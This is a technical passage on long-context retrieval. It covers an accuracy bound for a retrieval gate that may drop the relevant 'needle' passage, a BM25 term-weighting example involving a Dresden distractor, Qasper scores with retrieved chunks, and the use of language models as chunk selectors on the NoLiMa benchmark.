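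Their formula for this trade-off doesn't express the cost. If $\eta$ is the probability that the gate drops the needle, they add $\eta$ to the upper limit on accuracy, so a worse gate gets a higher limit. Their own assumptions support a stricter version. A model that never sees the needle can do no better than the guessing rate $a_0$, which gives

$$a_0 + (1-a_0)(1-\eta)\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma + \tau\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}{\sigma}\right)\right]^K$$

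The limit in the invented example used earlier for the theorem was 86% with 1,000 distractors and 99% with 100. A gate that cuts the distractors from 1,000 to 100 therefore raises the limit only if it drops the needle less than about one time in eight.

BM25 would do much worse on the Dresden question. It gives each shared word a weight that depends on how rare the word is. In a common version, a word found in $n$ of $M$ chunks has the weight

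$$\log\left(1 + \frac{M-n+0.5}{n+0.5}\right)$$

In a text of 32,000 tokens split into 128 chunks, "Dresden" occurs only in the newspaper sentence, so its weight is 4.5. "To", the only word that Yuki's sentence shares with the question, probably occurs in every chunk and has a weight of 0.004. The newspaper sentence's chunk would almost certainly rank first. The rank of the needle's chunk would depend on which of the question's common words appeared in the surrounding story. If the gate kept ten chunks and the other chunks ranked roughly at random, it would keep the needle about 7% of the time.

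Selecting the wrong passages can lower a model's score, even when the selector matches meaning as well as words. Wu and colleagues also tried filtering the text when the model answered, using embedding-based search. Their ordinary fine-tuned model scored 48.7 on Qasper with the full papers, but 40.5 with retrieved chunks of up to 500 tokens and 38.6 with retrieved sentences. It scored 47.6 with the marked evidence, so most of the loss came from retrieving the wrong text. They note that sentence-level search tends to favour sentences containing the names in the question, such as the newspaper sentence.

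A language model that reads each chunk with the question could be a better selector. Llama 3.3 70B recognized nearly all the needles this way in the check for NoLiMa's haystack filter. The selector would only have to keep the chunk with the needle, even if it ranked the newspaper sentence higher.

If the selector kept both sentences, the model would still have to choose between them in a short text. The base scores with the distractor, 93.8 for GPT-4o and 84.4 for Llama 3.3 70B, are a rough estimate of how accurate it would be. To recover the rest of the lost accuracy, the selector would also have to reject the article about Dresden.
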